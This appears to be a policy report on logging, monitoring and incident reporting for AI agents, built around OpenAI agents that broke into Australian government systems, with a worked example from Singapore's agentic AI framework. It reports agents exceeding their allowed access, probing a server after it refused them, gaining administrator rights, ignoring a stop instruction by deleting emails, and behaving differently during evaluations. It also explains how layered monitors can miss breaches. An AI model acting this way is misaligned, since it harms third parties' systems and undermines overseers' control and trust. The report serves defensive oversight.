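The account of the agents' activity on other websites changed too. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles initially described their dealings with three more government sites as "entirely normal". OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and had obtained configuration data and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* adds a fifth site, a New South Wales fire history service,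 where a model used crafted queries to infer details of the database that were not meant to be public.

### How each side could have noticed

OpenAI evidently had records of the June run, since its later review found the intrusion in them, but no alarm prompted anyone to look at the time. The company claims its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for an urgent review. It has also cut these research environments off from the live internet and now gives the models stored copies of web pages.

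The government's portal refused requests, ran unexpected commands and received a new file. Security software can raise an alert for each of these, but the portal was old, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. Albanese promised that the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

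The agent's access would have been harder to identify in the other sites' logs. The crime bureau's public mapping tool gives credentials to every visitor's browser, and the agent's requests carried the same ones as everyone else's. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents worked through third-party browsing and download services, so the institute's records may show the intermediary's address rather than OpenAI's. Six national cyber agencies have warned more generally that a misused agent can leave logs that look legitimate.

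### What a useful entry contains

The proposal to log AI agents' activity systematically goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper suggests agent identifiers, real-time monitoring to flag problems, and activity logs for investigating them afterwards.

An activity log needs enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct a single step. The entry below uses invented values to show how OpenAI could have recorded one action in the Medicare portal.

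| Field | Example | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 18 June 2026, 18:42:07 UTC | Where to look in the portal's own log |
| Agent | Research agent 0417, internal model, version 12 | Which other runs to search |
| User | None; automated evaluation, owned by the research team | Who answers for the run |
| Tool | Web request | Which tool's permissions to examine |
| Arguments | Address of the reporting page; a command to list the server's files | What the agent attempted |
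| Result | Success; 214 file names returned | Whether it worked and what came back |
| Policy applied | "Public web research", version 3: all web requests allowed | Why nothing stopped it |

Without the arguments, this request would be indistinguishable from millions of other web requests. The result shows whether the attempt failed or led to a breach. The policy field shows whether a control malfunctioned or, as in this example, worked as written but had no rule against sending commands to someone else's server.

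The entry should also include a number that links it to the rest of the run, because the refusals just before it show what the agent was doing. The agent must not be able to change the log. OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over part of the company's research network in July, and an agent with such rights could delete the evidence.

### Who holds which part

No single organisation normally has the whole record.

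| Holder | What its log can show | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The prompt, the model's written reasoning and the tool calls it proposes | What the deployer's software and the service did with a call, unless the result comes back to the model |
| Deployer | The user's request, the permissions, each call and its result | The model's full reasoning, and effects that the service does not report |
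| Toolmaker | Calls to its own tool, if it hosts the tool | The user's original request and the agent's other tools |
| Service | Incoming requests and their effects on its own systems | Whether an agent sent them, for whom and why |

The records a toolmaker receives depend on where the tool runs. A developer who publishes a free MCP server that people install on their own computers may receive none.

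OpenAI was both model provider and deployer in June, so it could connect the question about skin medicines with the command sent to the server. Services Australia could examine the server, including any changes the agent did not mention. Matching OpenAI's log with the server's requires accurate times and, ideally, an identifier that the agent sends with each request. OpenAI's email offered a briefing and "supporting evidence", but it could have included extracts from OpenAI's log so that the agency's staff knew immediately which date and times to search.

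When the developer and the deployer are different companies, the developer may keep no record of what an agent did. Under zero data retention, OpenAI discards a business customer's prompts and the model's responses once it has processed them. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes a feature that would let OpenAI monitor this traffic for risky activity without letting its staff read the content. This could catch misconduct that the monitor recognises at the time. But OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old runs, which it could not do under zero data retention because only the customer's log would remain.

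### Logging duties in the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Providers, under Article 19, and deployers, under Article 26(6), must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Like the other high-risk duties, these start on 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

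Article 12 requires specific log fields, such as the times of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It does not require logs from other high-risk systems to include the arguments of a tool call or the policy applied. The duties would not have covered the June run anyway, because looking up health statistics is not a high-risk purpose and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

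Six months can also be too short. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If the company had kept logs for only six months, by the October hearing it would have had nothing from before April. Investigators can ask for longer retention once they know of an incident. In August, US state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all materials relating to the Hugging Face intrusion (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Nobody could have sent such a letter about the Medicare portal then, because only OpenAI knew about the agent's access.

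### Who has to tell the owner

Several laws require companies to report incidents, but mostly to an authority rather than to the owner of the affected system. Article 73 of the AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report most serious incidents. For the most capable models, Article 55 requires a report to the AI Office without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets a five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. Five days from 12 August would have been 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI's email. But it is doubtful that these rules cover an unreleased model's intrusion in Australia, and the report would have gone to Brussels. California's SB 53 also has a 15-day limit, but its definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk.

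Australia's data breach law covers personal information and places the duty on the organisation that holds it, which has 30 days to assess a suspected breach. Services Australia could not assess a breach it did not know about. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* cites an official audit which found that, even for confirmed breaches, the agency had processed only 27% on time between July 2019 and June 2025.

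The government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it. The rule's effect would depend largely on when the reporting deadline starts. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying it spent the four weeks between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". A deadline that began only after a company had validated the facts would have permitted the same delay. If the deadline began with a reasonable suspicion, the system's owner would get some false alarms but could fix the flaw sooner, leaving less time for anyone else to find it.

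OpenAI has since begun notifying organisations when its models may have bypassed security controls, impaired a service or otherwise harmed a third party's website, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. By October it had notified more than 100. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that OpenAI alerted New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours and credits the company's new measures, including live monitoring. But that breach appears to be one from June that OpenAI disclosed in early October. If so, it is evidence that OpenAI gives notice faster after discovering a breach, but not that it detects breaches faster.

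### Fifty petabytes of records

A log prevents harm only if someone reads it in time to act, and OpenAI's logs are far too large for people to read. OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes, which would take one person 66 million years to read, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. AI models therefore do most of the reading, on about 7,000 dedicated processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

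Automated review can produce far more false alarms than real detections, because serious incidents are rare. Suppose that a billion runs include 1,000 breaches, and that a classifier catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs. It will flag 900 breaches and about a million harmless runs. If people spent five minutes checking each flagged run, it would take them about 83,000 hours.

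Tiered monitoring reduces this load by passing flagged runs to a slower and better reviewer. SiliconANGLE reported that in August OpenAI began using classifiers that examine a model's internal activity and tool use and send anomalies to a more advanced second set. If the second stage in the example has the same error rates as the first, about 1,000 false alarms and 810 breaches remain, which people can check in roughly 150 hours. However, the two stages together miss 190 breaches, compared with 100 for the first stage alone. If the same harmless behaviour confuses both stages, far more false alarms will get through.

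Keeping complete logs also creates a privacy risk. An office assistant's log contains its user's mail, and a full log of the Medicare run would contain the credentials the model retrieved, which would make the log worth stealing. A deployer can instead store only a digital fingerprint of each result, which can later confirm that the result matches a known file. But an investigator could not then read the result to find out whether it included credentials, a point on which OpenAI had to correct its first account.

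### Monitoring in proportion to risk

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together companies, researchers and civil-society groups, argued in 2026 that monitoring should be proportionate to risk. A deployer could then keep short records of harmless steps and reserve full logs and live checks for the few that could do damage. One version might look like this:

| What the agent does | What the deployer records | Who checks it, and when |
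|---|---|---|
| Reads a public web page | Time, tool, address and outcome | Software, on a sample of runs afterwards |
| Edits files in its own workspace | Full entry without file contents | Software, on every run |
| Tries another route after a refusal | Full entry with results | Software, immediately; staff if it looks deliberate |
| Sends a command to someone else's server | Full entry with results | A person, before the action runs |

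The Medicare case is a hard test for such a scheme. If OpenAI had set the level of monitoring by the task, a question about public health statistics would have received the lightest kind. The risk appeared only when the agent met a refusal and looked for a way around it, so monitoring would have to become stricter at that point in the run. But agents constantly meet refusals, such as expired links and pages that require a login, and most simply try another source. The software in the third row would have to distinguish an agent that looks for the same figure on another public website from one that starts probing the server that refused it.

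## Singapore's framework for organisations that deploy agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, offers organisations that build or buy agents guidance on judging an agent's risk, which they must do before they can match their controls to it. Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, places most duties on the companies that supply models and systems.

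Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the first version of the framework in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from her ministry, MDDI. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June to add a case study from the pharmaceutical company MSD. Both versions cover four areas: limiting risks at the planning stage, keeping people accountable, applying technical controls, and preparing users.

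Version 1.5 draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA added the risks of several agents working together, and added system complexity and reliance on outside suppliers as risk factors. It also added ways to detect inattentive reviewers, a procedure for reviewing later changes to an agent, and advice on when to enforce a limit through software instead of a prompt.

### Risk factors for a refund agent

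An online shop might want an agent to answer customers and issue refunds. IMDA distinguishes the agent's action-space, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy. The main risk factors apply to the shop as follows.

| Factor | What raises the risk | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of actions | Changing data as well as reading it, or having many tools | Reads orders, writes to customers and pays out money |
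| Reversibility | Actions that nobody can easily undo | The shop may never recover a mistaken refund |
| Sensitive data | Personal data, especially if the agent remembers it between sessions | Sees names, addresses and purchases |
| Outside access | Untrusted text coming in, or data going out | Any customer's message could contain planted instructions |
| Autonomy | Using its own judgement instead of a set procedure | Low if it follows a detailed returns policy |
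| Outside supplier | Little insight into how the agent works | High if a vendor hosts the agent |

IMDA gives no weights for these factors, so two organisations could rate the same agent differently. One of its case studies shows how a company might simplify the assessment. Dayos, an automation company, rated its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, proposes solutions for another 30% that an engineer must approve, and does not act on the riskiest 10%.

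The first group includes password resets, which Dayos considers fully reversible. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can restore the account but cannot take back what the impostor has read or copied. A deployer should therefore ask whether it can reverse an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

### Setting limits before the agent starts

The shop's leaders decide what the agent may be used for and which data it may read, and the product team builds those limits. IMDA recommends least privilege, preferably enforced through access controls rather than the prompt.

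A refund tool could accept an order number, an amount and a reason, but no account number, and always return the money to the original payment method. A planted message might then cause an undeserved refund, but it could not redirect the money to another account. The tool should also limit the total refund per order. If it only limited each call to $50, the agent could pay out $200 in four steps without asking anyone.

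With invented numbers, the shop's rules might look like this:

| Refund per order | Requests a month | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50 | 4,000 | The agent pays, and staff check a sample afterwards |
| Over $50, up to $500 | 900 | The agent prepares the refund, and a support worker decides |
| Over $500 | 100 | The agent passes the case to a person |

If each approval takes three minutes, staff spend 45 hours a month on the middle group, compared with 250 hours if they had to approve all 5,000 requests. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but it also accepts that continuous human oversight is impractical at scale. The $50 threshold is a compromise between the two. A daily cap on automatic refunds would limit the damage if an attacker took over the agent. The small refunds average $30 and normally total about $4,000 a day, so a cap of $6,000 would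 leave room for busy days.

The cybersecurity team gives the agent its own credential and lists it in a central register, along with the department responsible for it. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. This rule suits an employee's assistant better than a refund agent, which must issue refunds that customers have no right to issue themselves. The refund tool therefore has to check the order record to see whether a refund is due, rather than rely on the customer's description.

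Terminal 3, a data privacy company, limits its payroll agent in a similar way. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that sets which employee records the agent may use and how much it may transfer in total. Salaries and bank details stay inside protected hardware, and the agent receives only reference codes. The shop could likewise withhold card numbers from its agent.

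### Approval, testing and training

Support workers need short approval requests that show the order, the reason and the risk. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the refund or leave it pending. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they decide. A low override rate alone does not prove inattention, so the shop could also occasionally insert a request that staff should refuse, much as in Anthropic's study with paid testers.

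Before launch, the product team tests whether the agent follows the returns policy, calls the right tools with the right inputs and passes cases to a person when it should. IMDA recommends repeating each test because an agent can respond differently to the same input. If a fault appears in one run out of 200, 20 runs have a 9.5% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.995^20). The team would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance.

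The shop also has to test whether one customer can obtain another's data. The consultancy Knovel Engineering ran a similar test for the property company City Developments, using seven accounts with different access rights. It asked indirect questions about information that each account was not entitled to see, then compared the answers with those given to authorised users.

Tests by Google and three Singapore agencies found problems of this kind in agents that operate a computer. In a significant number of cases, an agent applying for social assistance included personal details that the application did not need. In some runs of another test, the agent opened arbitrary web addresses because a malicious chatbot told it to.

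IMDA recommends starting with experienced users, low-risk systems or a few trusted tools. Once the refund agent is running, the product team monitors its work, and the cybersecurity team responds to attacks. They should watch for sudden increases in refunds and repeated failed calls. They should also test the agent together with any other agents it will interact with. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that grants refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks the larger refunds. Each could pass its own tests, yet one might promise a customer a refund that the other refuses.

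Support staff need training to recognise and report the agent's common mistakes. Customers need to know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can decide and how to reach a person. IMDA also warns that employees may lose basic skills as agents take over routine work. If staff still handle some refunds themselves, the shop can keep operating when it has to switch the agent off.

### Duties outside the shop

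IMDA distinguishes model developers, platform and system providers, toolmakers, deployers and end users, and one company may have several of these roles. For the refund agent, a reasonable division would be:

| Party | Main duties | What it may be unable to see or control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Tests the model, trains it to resist planted instructions and explains its limits | The shop's tools and returns policy |
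| Agent vendor | Provides working permissions, approval screens and logs, and announces changes | Whether the shop uses them properly |
| Toolmaker, such as a payment company | Validates inputs, offers narrow credentials and records calls | Why the agent requested a refund |
| Deployer (the shop) | Chooses the use, tools and limits, tests the whole system and answers for the result | The model's training and the supplier's code |
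| Support worker | Reviews refunds and reports errors | Steps that the screen leaves out |
| Customer | Checks the agent's answers and reports problems | The agent's permissions |

A shop that depends on suppliers can get some of what it needs through contracts. IMDA recommends asking suppliers for information about the agent's capabilities and data handling, separate credentials for each agent, and records of its tool calls. If the supplier does not provide these, the shop should limit the agent's access to sensitive data or choose another product. MSD similarly restricts vendors' agents to the vendors' own platforms by default.

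### An over-privileged agent with a trusted identity

Cybersecurity agencies from five countries recommend a more cautious approach. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive process instead. CISA (2026), one of the partner agencies, announced the guidance on 1 May.

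Read strictly, this advice would rule out the refund agent because it handles both money and personal data. But IMDA would let the shop proceed if it considered the remaining risk tolerable.

The agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. An organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off because the requests come from a trusted agent, and the audit log looks normal because the agent routinely approves payments.

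A unique identity would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker acted through the real agent. The agencies also recommend a register of trusted agents, but this agent would have been on it. Narrower permissions and a fresh check before each payment would have helped more. The agencies also advise operators to prevent agents from writing to logs, and to reduce an agent's permissions automatically if it behaves unexpectedly.

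Their second scenario is similar to the refund agent example. An agent that sorts support tickets includes another company's scheduling component, and this component has received broad access without a thorough review. An attacker compromises the component, uses permissions that the system checked earlier, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The shop's refund tool should therefore check every request, even one from another of the shop's agents.

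The agencies suggest that several agents approve medium-stakes actions and that a human reviewer also approve high-stakes ones. If the agents run on the same model, they may all miss the same problem, so they offer less protection than the same number of independent reviewers would.

### Approving the harness separately

In his report for the United Nations University, Liu argues that institutions should approve the model, the harness configuration and the application separately. Otherwise, someone who approves a model may in effect approve whatever harness a deployer later puts around it. He recommends documenting the harness in detail, including its tools, permissions, memory files and record-keeping rules. These are his own views, not the university's policy.

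The argument for a separate approval is that a deployer can change an agent considerably without replacing the model. Liu cites SkillsBench, which tests coding agents with and without skills. Carefully prepared skills raised the average success rate from 24.3% to 40.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 27.7% with these skills, while the larger Opus 4.5 scored 22.0% without them.

This makes IMDA's advice on later changes look too lenient about prompts. IMDA suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as prompt refinements, and a full review for a new model. But adding "always keep the customer happy" to the refund agent's instructions could affect thousands of refunds, perhaps more than a new model would. The shop should test the effect of a change to decide how carefully to review it, whichever part of the system it alters.

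The harness can also cause errors that a test of the model would miss. In long conversations, many harnesses replace earlier messages with a summary. If the summary omits a refund the agent already issued, the agent may try to issue it again. Liu notes that OpenAI returns some of these summaries in an encoded form that people cannot read, which would make such an error hard to investigate. The shop can prevent the second refund by having the refund tool check the order record.

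Stopping an agent is also a function of the harness. Liu describes an agent on the open-source platform OpenClaw that kept deleting a security researcher's emails after she told it to stop. IMDA's case study on OpenClaw likewise recommends enforcing human approval through system controls where possible.

Smaller organisations may find Liu's proposal hard to put into practice. He estimates that building a competent harness costs about as much as running the model, so many of them will rent one they cannot inspect or modify. He therefore wants public bodies to fund open harnesses, and buyers to favour systems with readable records and replaceable suppliers.

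### What deployers can and cannot control

Singapore's approach covers risks that rules on models miss. When the general assistant in the earlier example gained a payment tool, its maker had no new duties under the AI Act. Under IMDA's framework, adding the tool would be a reason to review the agent again, and the deployer would have to consider the payment amounts, the users and whether a payment could be reversed.

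However, a company that skips the review does not break any of the framework's rules. Its liability under other laws gives it a reason to be careful, but those laws may apply only after a customer has lost money.

Even a careful deployer must trust parts of the system it cannot examine. A small shop, for example, has little power to demand technical details from a large AI company. It can test the agent from outside, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations. A supplier can also change a tool after the shop has tested it.

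The framework offers little protection against deployers who intend to cause harm. A fraudster who sets up an agent to deceive people has no reason to follow voluntary advice, so others have to stop the agent, such as the model's developer or the services it tries to use. The framework does address attacks on a company's agent. The six agencies add the case of an insider who asks a software-update agent to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes them, which narrow permissions would prevent.

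Evidence that companies have adopted the framework is limited to their own accounts. The June edition contains 15 case studies, including IMDA's on OpenClaw. Some describe practices that predate the framework. GovTech, the government's technology agency, began gradually introducing coding agents in October 2025, three months before the framework's launch. Others fit the advice poorly. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, designed its system of 26 internal agents to access as much information as possible, although IMDA recommends giving agents the minimum.

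The results in the case studies mostly concern efficiency. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, and Cyber Sierra reports cutting a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. IMDA does not report how many organisations follow the framework or whether those that do have fewer incidents. To find out, it would need comparable records from companies that do and do not follow the advice, including records of errors that staff caught before they caused harm.
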